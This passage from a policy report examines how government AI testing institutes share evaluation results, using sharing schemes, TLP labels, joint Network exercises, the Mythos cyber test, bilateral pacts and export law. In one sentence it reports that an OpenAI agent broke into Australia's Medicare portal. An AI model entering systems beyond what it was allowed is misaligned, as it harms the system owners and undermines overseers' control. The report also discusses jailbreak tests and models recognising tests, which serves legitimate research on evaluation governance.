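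None of the ratings is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues do not tell rivals to avoid infrastructure and evaluations. They describe the ratings as preliminary. The ratings are expert judgements, so the small gap between evaluations and infrastructure deserves little weight.

### Which work should come first?

Thurnherr's scheme would start with standards, incident definitions, test software and lessons about running an institute. Bucknall and colleagues would start with protocols, which they take to include standards and incident definitions, and then move to verification. Both therefore favour standards and incident definitions, which countries can work on with almost anyone.

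The schemes mostly agree about test software. Thurnherr would share it by default. Bucknall and colleagues place it under infrastructure, their worst-rated area, but that category also includes shared computer clusters, and they say that Inspect and its Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot, probably do not expose sensitive details. Thurnherr's list does not include verification, perhaps because friendly institutes can usually take each other's word about what they tested. An agreement between rivals, who cannot rely on that trust, may be worthless without some way to check compliance.

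Both rankings are based on how safe the work is to share, not how much good sharing it would do. Thurnherr describes benefits but sorts items by risk, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits of each area to later research. A definition of an incident helps protect people only once someone reports an incident, while the evaluations that are hardest to share concern some of the worst dangers.

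Taking both into account, incident definitions and reporting contacts should still come first. They are cheap, and their absence slowed the response in Australia. Research on whether tests measure what they are meant to should come next, since every institute's results depend on it and it rarely requires revealing dangerous details. After that, the order depends on the recipient. Partners would gain most from exchanging results on dangerous abilities, within a small group where necessary. Rivals should start on verification early, because the methods will take time to develop. Shared computing clusters can wait, as they are expensive and hard to police.

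### One cyber evaluation in five parts

"Evaluation results" is a broad category, and institutes already divide it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a simulated attack on a company network. AISI publicly reported that the attack has 32 steps, that it would take a person about 20 hours, and that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. It put a fuller description of the network in a separate paper.

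Suppose another institute runs a similar test a month before a model's release. The model takes over the network in 4 of 10 attempts. It also finds two flaws, unknown to the program's maker, in a real database program that the simulation includes. The table shows how the institute might divide the material. Thurnherr does not list transcripts or newly found flaws, so the answers for those come from applying her two questions. The audiences and dates are illustrative.

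| Part | Answer under Thurnherr's scheme | Main risk with a rival | First audience | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Withhold from the Network before the model's release, then case by case | Small | The developer and one close ally | Public on the model's release day |
| Task descriptions | Case by case | Exposes knowledge of attack methods | Institutes that run cyber tests | Public summary on release day; full tasks when the institute retires the test |
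| Elicitation settings | Case by case | Helps the rival get more out of its own models | Named testers at institutes with intelligence ties | Review after six months |
| Full transcripts | Withhold from the Network | Exposes tasks, settings and flaws together | The developer and two outside checkers | Edited extracts to the Network after three months; yearly review of the rest |
| Unpatched flaws | Withhold from the Network | Gives an opening for attack | The program's maker, on the day of discovery | Public after the repair, or after 90 days |

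Rivals read public reports, so the institute must publish only what it could safely give a rival. Bucknall and colleagues would probably not recommend a joint cyber evaluation with a rival, but that is no reason to withhold the headline score, since a capable rival can run its own tests once the model is on sale.

The score means little without the test conditions. AISI states in a later report that its simulated networks are small and undefended, and that the attacker starts with access to them. In the same report, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. A reader who did not know which version AISI had tested could easily be wrong about the score by a factor of two. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that authors should state the model version, the test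 environment, the tools around the model and the main uncertainties. An institute can normally publish all of this without helping an attacker. It can also publish some elicitation settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, while withholding the exact prompts and tools.

A comparison with medicine in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) supports this division. Drug companies do not publish how they make a drug, but they publish how they planned a trial and what side effects it found. Doctors need that evidence, but they don't need to know how the drug is made. The analogy is weaker for a test of hacking ability, because some of the evidence also shows how to hack.

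Evaluation transcripts record everything the model tried and what happened. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full transcripts help outsiders confirm results and catch faulty methods, but may contain hazardous details. Editors can remove sensitive material that has no bearing on the result. In a cyber evaluation, though, the successful attack is the result, so someone outside the institute should read the full transcript. Having two trusted checkers read it is far less risky than sending it to ten institutes.

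Information about software flaws needs to be shared fastest, and neither scheme helps much with that. Thurnherr's is meant for sharing with institutes and Bucknall and colleagues' for sharing with rival states, but the maker of the flawed program is neither. If the maker is in a rival country, the institute should probably still tell it, since hospitals and companies at home may use the same program. A government that hopes to use the flaw for spying may disagree. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, recommends putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness when sharing this kind of information. OpenAI put completeness first when it warned Australia.

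### How a label travels with a document

Once the institute has sent the task descriptions to a partner, the partner needs to know whether it may pass them on. Computer security teams have a simple system for this, the Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* traces it to a British government body in 1999. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, has maintained the standard since 2015. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter version:

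- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people present at a meeting.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows recipients to tell people in their own organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows them to tell the organisation's clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR puts no limit on sharing.

The sender prints the label at the top and bottom of every page. In an email, the label goes directly before the information and preferably in the subject line too. The sender can add further restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must get the sender's explicit permission. If the UK institute sent its task descriptions to Canada as TLP:AMBER+STRICT and the Canadians wanted to show them to Japan, they would have to ask the UK institute first. The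 Japanese copy would carry a label too, so the UK institute would still control any further sharing if everyone followed the rules.

In the invented example, the institute would send the full task descriptions as TLP:AMBER+STRICT and the elicitation settings and transcripts as TLP:RED. The headline score would become TLP:CLEAR on release day. TLP:AMBER suits the report on the flaws because the program's maker may need to warn its customers before a fix is ready. Once the flaws are fixed, the report could also become TLP:CLEAR.

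The labels are already used for some information about AI. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes how companies can voluntarily tell CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, about threats to AI systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*, the playbook uses the protocol to control who sees this information. The fact sheet is labelled TLP:CLEAR.

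AI institutes would have to agree on some definitions before using the labels. If the sender of a TLP:GREEN document does not say which community it means, recipients should assume the cybersecurity and defence community, which is far larger than the Network. The "clients" of a body with national responsibility include its stakeholders and constituents, so an institute might think that TLP:AMBER allows it to send test results to companies in its own country, including competitors of the company whose model it tested. It is also unclear whether an institute inside a ministry counts as a separate organisation. A short agreement among the members could settle these questions.

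Labels depend on recipients choosing to obey them. FIRST says that the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is not a formal classification scheme, does not cover encryption or the handling of information, and should not affect freedom-of-information laws. The protocol also restricts who may see a document but not how they may use it. A partner could use TLP:RED elicitation settings to improve its own country's models without breaking the rule, as long as it showed the settings to no one else. *AI Security Priorities* recommends stronger measures than labels, including enforceable handling rules, limits on use and technical controls on access. Labels are good enough for partners who want to behave well and need to know what the sender expects, but they offer almost no protection against a rival.

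### Problems with sorting

The categories in both schemes are too coarse. Thurnherr says this about her own scheme and expects that splitting its categories would leave fewer answers unclear. Five of her 14 kinds of information fall into the case-by-case group, where the scheme gives the least guidance. In the invented evaluation, no single answer would have suited all five parts, which suggests that institutes should sort the parts of a document separately. However, finer sorting takes more work. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a panel of experts inspect sensitive evidence behind papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, starting with at most five papers per conference.

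Sometimes it is enough to separate general findings from sensitive details. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop about estimating the chance that AI leads to a given harm. Participants favoured sharing general insights widely and restricting detailed scenarios and numbers to trusted technical bodies. They added that the structure of an estimate may often be more useful to others than its numbers. For example, a list of the steps in an attack applies in many countries, but the chance of success at each step depends on local defences and also shows an attacker where those defences are weakest. If this is typical, institutes can often share the more useful part of an estimate without revealing the more dangerous part.

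Sensitivity also changes over time, and a TLP label has no expiry date unless the sender adds one. A fixed date suits test scores, which lose most of their commercial value when the model goes on sale. It is less suitable for elicitation methods, which can become more dangerous. Thurnherr warns that such methods could help people misuse future models as well as existing ones, and a prompt that gets little out of a weak model may get much more out of a strong one. The table therefore sets a date for reviewing the elicitation settings without promising to release them. Thurnherr's scheme also needs regular review, as she acknowledges, because institutes may gain new legal powers and the Network's membership may change.

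Neither scheme covers information that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination. One institute might publish a summary of a simulated network, another might describe the tools it gave the model, and a third might report which step most often failed. Each report could pass Thurnherr's questions, yet an attacker might learn from all three what to improve. Checking for this gets harder as reports accumulate, since ten items form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, not counting larger groups. An institute can reduce the risk by recording what it has sent to whom and judging each new item together with what the recipient already has. But it can't see everything that other institutes have released, so at least those working on the same danger should compare their records.

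Perhaps the most troublesome objection is that whoever holds the information decides how sensitive it is. A company with a bad test result can call it too dangerous to publish, and an institute that depends on that company for access to models may be tempted to agree. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a review panel that could overrule such decisions if it found the material not sensitive enough to withhold. The panel would have five to seven members from universities and AI institutes, and anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years would step aside. If no outsider could see the evidence for a claim, the authors could include the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

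A conference has this power because it can reject a paper. Nobody can overrule a government in the same way, but partner institutes can refuse to rely on a claim if they have not seen the evidence.

Partners also need to know when a result has been withheld. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would have researchers register a restriction and the reason for it immediately, then release the material once the danger has passed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement under which a developer could block an outside assessor's findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. Either approach could create what Bostrom called an attention hazard. An institute could avoid most of this hazard by registering every evaluation, including routine ones, on the day it starts. A single entry would then reveal little, but outsiders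 could still count how many results the institute never released.

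## What do the government AI institutes share with one another today?

The AI institutes mostly share ways of testing models. Public records show them exchanging code, translations, test tasks and the logs of finished tests. Governments have also promised to exchange information about new capabilities, and sometimes staff, but there is much less evidence that they do. Some of these exchanges would be secret, so the closest allies probably tell each other more than the public record shows.

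### The Network

The main forum is the Network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes Germany and Italy, which had signed the statement on which the Network was founded, as possible members, but in September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would be the last to join for the time being. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that four countries outside the Network have since set up institutes: Germany, Brazil, Israel and China.

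Members tend to meet alongside large machine-learning conferences, as they did in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026. They do not seem to have announced another meeting between Seoul and early December 2026.

In San Diego, members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, which should help the public trust and adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) instead says the United States takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American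 values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members can agree on how to measure a model even if they want the measurements for different reasons, but those reasons matter more when they decide who else may see a result.

The American member has also changed its name since the Network began, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the American standards agency. The Canadian AI Safety Institute uses the same initials.

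### Why three institutes got different scores

Just before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model to see whether they would get the same results. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and ran it on public tests using two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores, in per cent:

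| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | How it asked the reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

In mathematics, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their scores at first differed by 6.5 percentage points. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the model's answers together, and found two differences in their methods. They had set different limits on the length of an answer, and their software picked out the final answer in different ways. A score understates the model's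 ability in mathematics if long reasoning reaches the limit before the model gives its answer, or if the software misses a correct answer in an unexpected format. After the institutes fixed these problems, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

The reading test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The American and British scores differed by more than nine points because the American team had spent extra time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering. These were choices, so there was no error to correct. The team made both changes together, so the scores do not show which helped more.

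Institutes can close a gap caused by a bug by exchanging code and logs, but to settle one caused by a difference in elicitation, they have to agree on what they want to know. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do for someone who works hard at it, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get.

The institutes knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but used them because they wanted to study the process. The exercise therefore shows that they can exchange code and logs about a model anyone can download, but it is no evidence that they would do the same for a secret test or an unreleased model.

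### Joint tests of languages and agents

A second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models behave differently across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore put the questions to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew each language well checked its grades.

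The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human checkers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. An institute without speakers of those languages would have had little reason to doubt its results. Small institutes can therefore help large ones by providing native speakers, even if their countries have no frontier companies. The human checks were also limited, because some languages had few reviewers and the reviewers graded only one run of the test in each language.

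The same exercise tested whether Mistral Large could solve hacking problems. France contributed a test it had developed for internal use, and the UK institute ran it alongside a public test called Cybench, allowing ten attempts at each problem. This is the clearest published case of one institute giving another something that was not already public. The members also agreed beforehand on how to prompt the model for these tests, and found that this saved time because they didn't have to work out afterwards why their results differed.

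A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. One part, led by Singapore, checked whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. It used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Models in the earlier, conversational exercise had reached about 99%, but the exercises used different models and topics, so agents' extra freedom may not explain the whole drop.

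The models that graded the agents were also unreliable. One disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. Suppose humans judged 40 of 100 runs safe. A grader that disagreed about 25 runs, always by being too lenient, would report 65 as safe. Real disagreements go both ways, so the error would normally be smaller, but it could still hide most differences between languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the automatic graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

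The UK institute led the other part, on hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two open-weight models with the same settings, then each varied something different, such as the number of attempts or the tools available. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. Raising the randomness of the output made one model worse and barely affected the other, so using a single setting for all models may be unfair to some. The agents ran into faults in the test machines in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the agents might have solved more of them on working machines.

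The published account identifies the models only as A to F. Other testers can still learn from the method, but a government cannot use the account to find out which company's agent leaks data.

### Who does the work

Members do very different jobs in the joint exercises. The table lists their main contributions to the two larger ones, according to members' accounts.

| Member | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
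|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the language tests | Led the tests of leaks and fraud |
| United Kingdom | Ran the hacking tests | Led and ran the hacking tests |
| Japan | Helped lead the language tests; repeated them in Japanese | Checked the English grades; translated and graded |
| Australia | Repeated the language tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests; checked grades |
| France | Supplied a hacking test | Wrote new tasks; ran variations |
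| South Korea | Translated the hacking tests | Ran variations; checked grades |
| European Union | Took part in the language tests | Ran hacking tests |
| Kenya | Graded Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis | Wrote new tasks; translated and graded |
| Canada | Took part in the language tests | Translated and graded |
| United States | Helped analyse the hacking tests | Not listed |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds that in every exercise the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Four other members contributed substantially to the design of the agent tests. Of these, only Kenya, which wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, did not run models. The documents do not show whether institutes that ran no models lacked the staff and computers or preferred other work. Either way, an institute that only translates and grades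 gets little practice at running tests, so joint exercises may do less for its independence than its participation suggests.

The American role also shrank. The United States helped lead the pilot and contributed analysis to the next exercise, but it is not listed among the participants in the agent tests. CAISI hosted the Network's San Diego meeting, so the United States has not left the Network.

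A government can also take part by using outside experts. Australia did not yet have an institute in July 2025, and the Australian Government says its contribution to the agent tests came from a national research agency, a university and two private organisations. This is a cheap way to start, but the government then needs rules on what it may share with people outside government.

Budgets are hard to compare because the available figures cover different things. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), reports a plan to spend $50 million on expanding the Canadian institute. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* mentions a $1 million partnership with the UK institute, signed in July 2025, to fund research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Neither figure shows how many people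 can run a difficult evaluation, which a partner would most want to know.

### What the members have agreed

After the San Diego meeting, the Network set out what its members agree on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points. For example, testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. They should also check transcripts for problems, state how uncertain the results are, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. Disagreement over the first of these points was enough to produce the nine-point gap in the reading test.

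The same document lists questions on which members had not agreed. One is how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, rather than the model alone. Another is whether a test should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. A third is what information testers should share, even though the group was founded partly to share findings.

In July 2026 the members completed their first detailed guidance, the Network's *Best Practice*. It tells testers to divide their questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70% to 80% for adjusting their prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test. If testers adjusted their prompts on the final test questions, the score would partly reflect how well the prompts fit those particular questions.

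Dividing the questions this way makes the final score less precise. With 200 questions, the score would be based on only 40 to 60. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the gap in the pilot's mathematics scores could have been due to chance. The guidance describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each set matters more. A tester with few questions might do better to adjust the prompts on a different test.

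It also recommends that testers keep complete logs, including the exact model version, the company that ran it, the settings and the code version. The company matters because different companies may run the same model in ways that change what it can do. Testers should also check for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online, and report any sign that a model has recognised a test. These records would help two institutes find the cause of a disagreement in days, whereas the pilot relied on weekly meetings between experts.

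The guidance covers automatically graded questions, mostly about what a model can do. It leaves out most of the tests that governments care about, including tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also excludes designing new tests and interpreting results. It is written for outside testers, including private firms, and sets no rules for sharing results between institutes.

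Three members separately published answers to some of the open questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their answers. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France about choosing tests when money and time are short. France advises asking first what decision the result could change, and running a quick test before an expensive one. Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that testers publish their purpose, methods, model settings and uncertainties, but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. The UK institute's summary gives sensitive weapons material, hacking datasets and jailbreak methods as examples of details to withhold.

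Canada's advice would divide a report in much the same way as Thurnherr's questions, and it helps an institute decide what to publish. The institute would still have to decide which partners can see the details it withholds, and those partners may need them to repeat the test.

### One evaluation: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. CEPA reports that the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week. Other governments could read about the simulated network attack, but they could not run the test on Mythos Preview. This meant no second foreign institute could check the score the way the three institutes had checked each other's scores in the pilot.

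Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that many countries wanted "to learn some of the lessons from what AISI is doing". She named France, Germany and Canada as countries Britain would work with, and promised guidance in July on evaluating models. The Network published guidance that month, but it excluded tests of agents, such as the network attack. The Seoul meeting made agents the next topic, so the lessons most relevant to Mythos Preview may follow in a later document.

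As far as is publicly known, the UK institute had access and the others got a report. Neither CEPA nor Reuters mentions whether the UK institute privately gave allies more than it published, such as transcripts or elicitation settings. It may have done so without announcing it, or its agreement with Anthropic may have prevented it.

Relying on a public report is risky because secondhand accounts of it can exaggerate. CEPA describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. A minister who read only that, and not the UK institute's caveat that its simulated networks are undefended, might think the test showed much more than it did. A partner institute with the full transcripts could correct that impression, which is a practical reason to share them with at least one partner.

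The UK institute had this access because Anthropic granted it. The institute has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, but it has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported in 2024 that eight large developers had voluntarily agreed to let the institute check their models before release, but that it then had difficulty getting access to them. The American institute also relied on agreements with companies in 2024, and the commerce secretary has instructed CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards. The European Union's requests have more legal weight because of its AI Act, and its code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

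Institutes also limit what they pass on because a company might refuse the next test. CEPA credits the UK institute with finding more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, all fixed before release. The developer needed that information first and would have gained nothing if the institute had also told nine other governments. An institute can therefore do a lot of good while sharing very little internationally.

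Foreign governments may still want independent results. According to CEPA, the United States has run a classified programme for testing models since June 2026, and governments elsewhere do not want to rely on its assessments or on the companies' own claims. El Balad, an Egyptian news outlet, reported that around the beginning of December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries and said he had asked it to work with industry on new international standards. The offer could mean anything from advice on test design to joint access to a model.

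### Agreements between two countries

Governments also make agreements in pairs, which can go further than a group of ten because each side has only one partner to trust. The first important one is between the United Kingdom and the United States, which agreed in 2024 to share information and develop evaluations together, as The Logic reports. Through this agreement, the two institutes have helped lead the pilot and written a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the Network's guidance cites.

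Later agreements give more detail about what governments intend. The table compares the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, signed in 2024, with the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Its information on the agreement between Australia and Canada comes from an Australian Government summary and from a statement by ministers Ayres and Charlton in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*.

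| Agreement | On information | On staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | "creating pathways for the sharing of expertise" | "facilitate professional exchanges and secondments" |
| Australia–Canada, early 2026 | "exchanging information on AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations" | "exchange talent" |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | "share information on frontier AI capabilities" | "open the door to staff exchanges" |
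| UK–Canada, October 2026 | "regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methodologies" | "exploring staff exchanges" |

The British and Canadian governments said in 2024 that they would put measures in place for staff to move between their institutes. In October 2026 they were still "exploring" the idea. Some people may have moved in the meantime, but the governments would probably have said so in the new text if exchanges were already routine. The lack of routine exchanges is a pity, because much of the skill in testing is in small decisions that nobody writes down. A visiting tester might have noticed the answer-length problem in the pilot early on.

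Under the 2024 agreement, the UK institute was also to share its priority access to a national computing facility with the Canadian institute for joint research. The renewed agreement does not repeat this, though it mentions "coordinated evaluation activities", again as something to explore.

Australia's agreement with Britain is worded cautiously too. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) lists shared information, joint research and support for the Network, but not staff exchanges. It also says Australia's institute was still being set up. Less than a month later, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The agreement could not have led to a warning then, because institutes can only share information that one of them already has.

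Britain has made similar statements with two countries outside the Network. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports an agreement on research, testing and standards. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain and Norway committed in November 2026 to "explore" cooperation in areas including the exchange of knowledge about what advanced systems can do. These statements may lead to an exchange of results, but so far they show only that the governments want one.

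### How sensitive information travels

The renewed agreement between Britain and Canada is unusual because it specifies how to share secret material. The governments plan to improve information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades. The agreement with Norway includes a similar, smaller arrangement for sharing cybersecurity advice through the two countries' national security agencies.

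Using existing channels makes sense because the Five Eyes already have cleared staff, secure networks and rules about who may pass on what. The Network would need years to build these. In 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested sharing within such a group.

Relying on the Five Eyes also divides the Network. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so Japan, France, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union would need another way to share sensitive results. Singapore has led more of the Network's joint testing than most of those four, and France supplied the hacking test that the UK institute ran. If sensitive results stay within the Five Eyes, some of the institutes best able to check them will not see them, although New Zealand, which is not in the Network, might.

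The best public evidence that the Five Eyes work together on AI is a warning their cyber security agencies issued in June 2026. The agencies told organisations to expect frontier models to transform both hacking and defence within months. They must have discussed the warning to agree on its text, but it does not show whether they exchanged test results.

The institutes have no publicly known shared secure system for testing models or storing sensitive results. In the pilot, they exchanged code and logs about a public model, and the account describes no special platform. Inspect and Moonshot give institutes a common way to run tests, but they do not control who sees a model or a result. The February 2025 account does not describe how France's hacking test reached the UK institute. Five Eyes channels can carry a secret report, but there is no public evidence that a second institute can use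 them to run its own tests on a model such as Mythos Preview.

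## What do company contracts, export law and secrecy rules let an institute pass on?

An institute that tests an unreleased model is working with a company's material, and the company may set conditions on who else sees the results. Most of these companies are American, so US export law can also apply, and it still covers some material after that material leaves the country. If a test draws on intelligence or weapons knowledge, a government may also classify the results. A British institute that wants to show a result to Canada may therefore need consent from the company, its own government and the United States.

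### What companies and institutes have agreed

The British government has published memorandums that its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed with three developers. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues the company's research partnership with the UK AI Security Institute. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a programme for sharing technical information. *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises the most, including "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models.

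None of these documents is legally binding, and none specifies whether the institute may pass what it learns to another government. The Google DeepMind memorandum has rules for personal data, but they don't cover a model's score on a hacking test. All three documents allow for separate binding agreements, and any confidentiality terms are probably in those. The parties do not seem to have published any such agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how much the institute may share.

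The institute has also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the memorandum gives the two sides "shared access to data and ideas" and provides for joint publications. The first topics are monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and AI's effects on the economy. Research on either topic is much easier to publish than a test of weapons knowledge.

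Less is public about the American agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in August 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions. The second announcement mentions information-sharing but no foreign partner. The omission is only weak evidence of a change, because neither announcement includes the text of an agreement.

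In at least one case, the UK institute has shared test results with the American institute. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in 2024 and passed on the results, as Alder reported for FedScoop. Anthropic mentioned this in its launch post, so it presumably had no objection. A UK government factsheet says the institute's findings inform its work with "international counterparts", but doesn't name them or say how much detail the institute shares.

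A country can also approach a developer directly. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic that provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. This could make Australia less dependent on what Britain is allowed to pass on, although the memorandum has no legal effect and includes no promise of access to unreleased models.

### The risk of losing access

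In AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A company that dislikes how an institute handled one set of results can therefore refuse the next test. Suppose a test is worth *V* to the institute's own country and to the developer, and that sharing the results with partners would add *S*. If the institute keeps the results to itself, it has a 90% chance of testing the company's next model. If it shares them, the chance falls to 60%. For the next test, sharing is better only when

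0.6 × (*V* + *S*) > 0.9 × *V*

which means that *S* must be more than half of *V*. The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how companies react. If the company agrees to the sharing beforehand, as seems to have happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the chance may not fall at all.

The risk also depends on who produced the information. An institute that wrote its own test can give the questions to a partner without revealing anything about a company's model. Scores and transcripts from an unreleased model reveal much more about the company's work. This difference may help explain why the Network's members have mostly exchanged methods, and why they ran their joint tests on models that anyone can download. In the United States, officials who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can also face criminal charges, whatever the agreement with the company says.

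If a law compelled access, companies could no longer threaten to refuse it, but they would probably still be somewhat reluctant to help. NIST says that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. A company that is only complying with the law might supply the ordinary version, answer questions slowly and keep its engineers out of the discussion. The law could require more, but its drafters would have to know what to specify.

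### How American export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers them. "Technology" here means information that someone needs in order to develop, make or use a product, such as a design or a technical manual. A researcher who wants to send technology abroad has to ask four questions:

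1. Do the rules cover it? They leave out published information and the results of fundamental research.
2. Is it on the Commerce Control List, which names sensitive items and the reasons for controlling them? Anything that the rules cover but the list does not name goes into a general category called EAR99.
3. Who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose? EAR99 items usually need no licence, but there are exceptions for embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and some military uses.
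4. If it needs a licence, does one of the standing exceptions apply?

Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Showing someone a document or explaining the technology aloud is enough. If an American laboratory shows a controlled design to a visiting Canadian, it has exported the design to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons under this rule.

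Export law affects plans to lend staff. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom includes "exchanging talent" between the two institutes. A British tester who spent six months at CAISI would be a foreign person, so CAISI would need to check what it could show her, even if the material never left the building.

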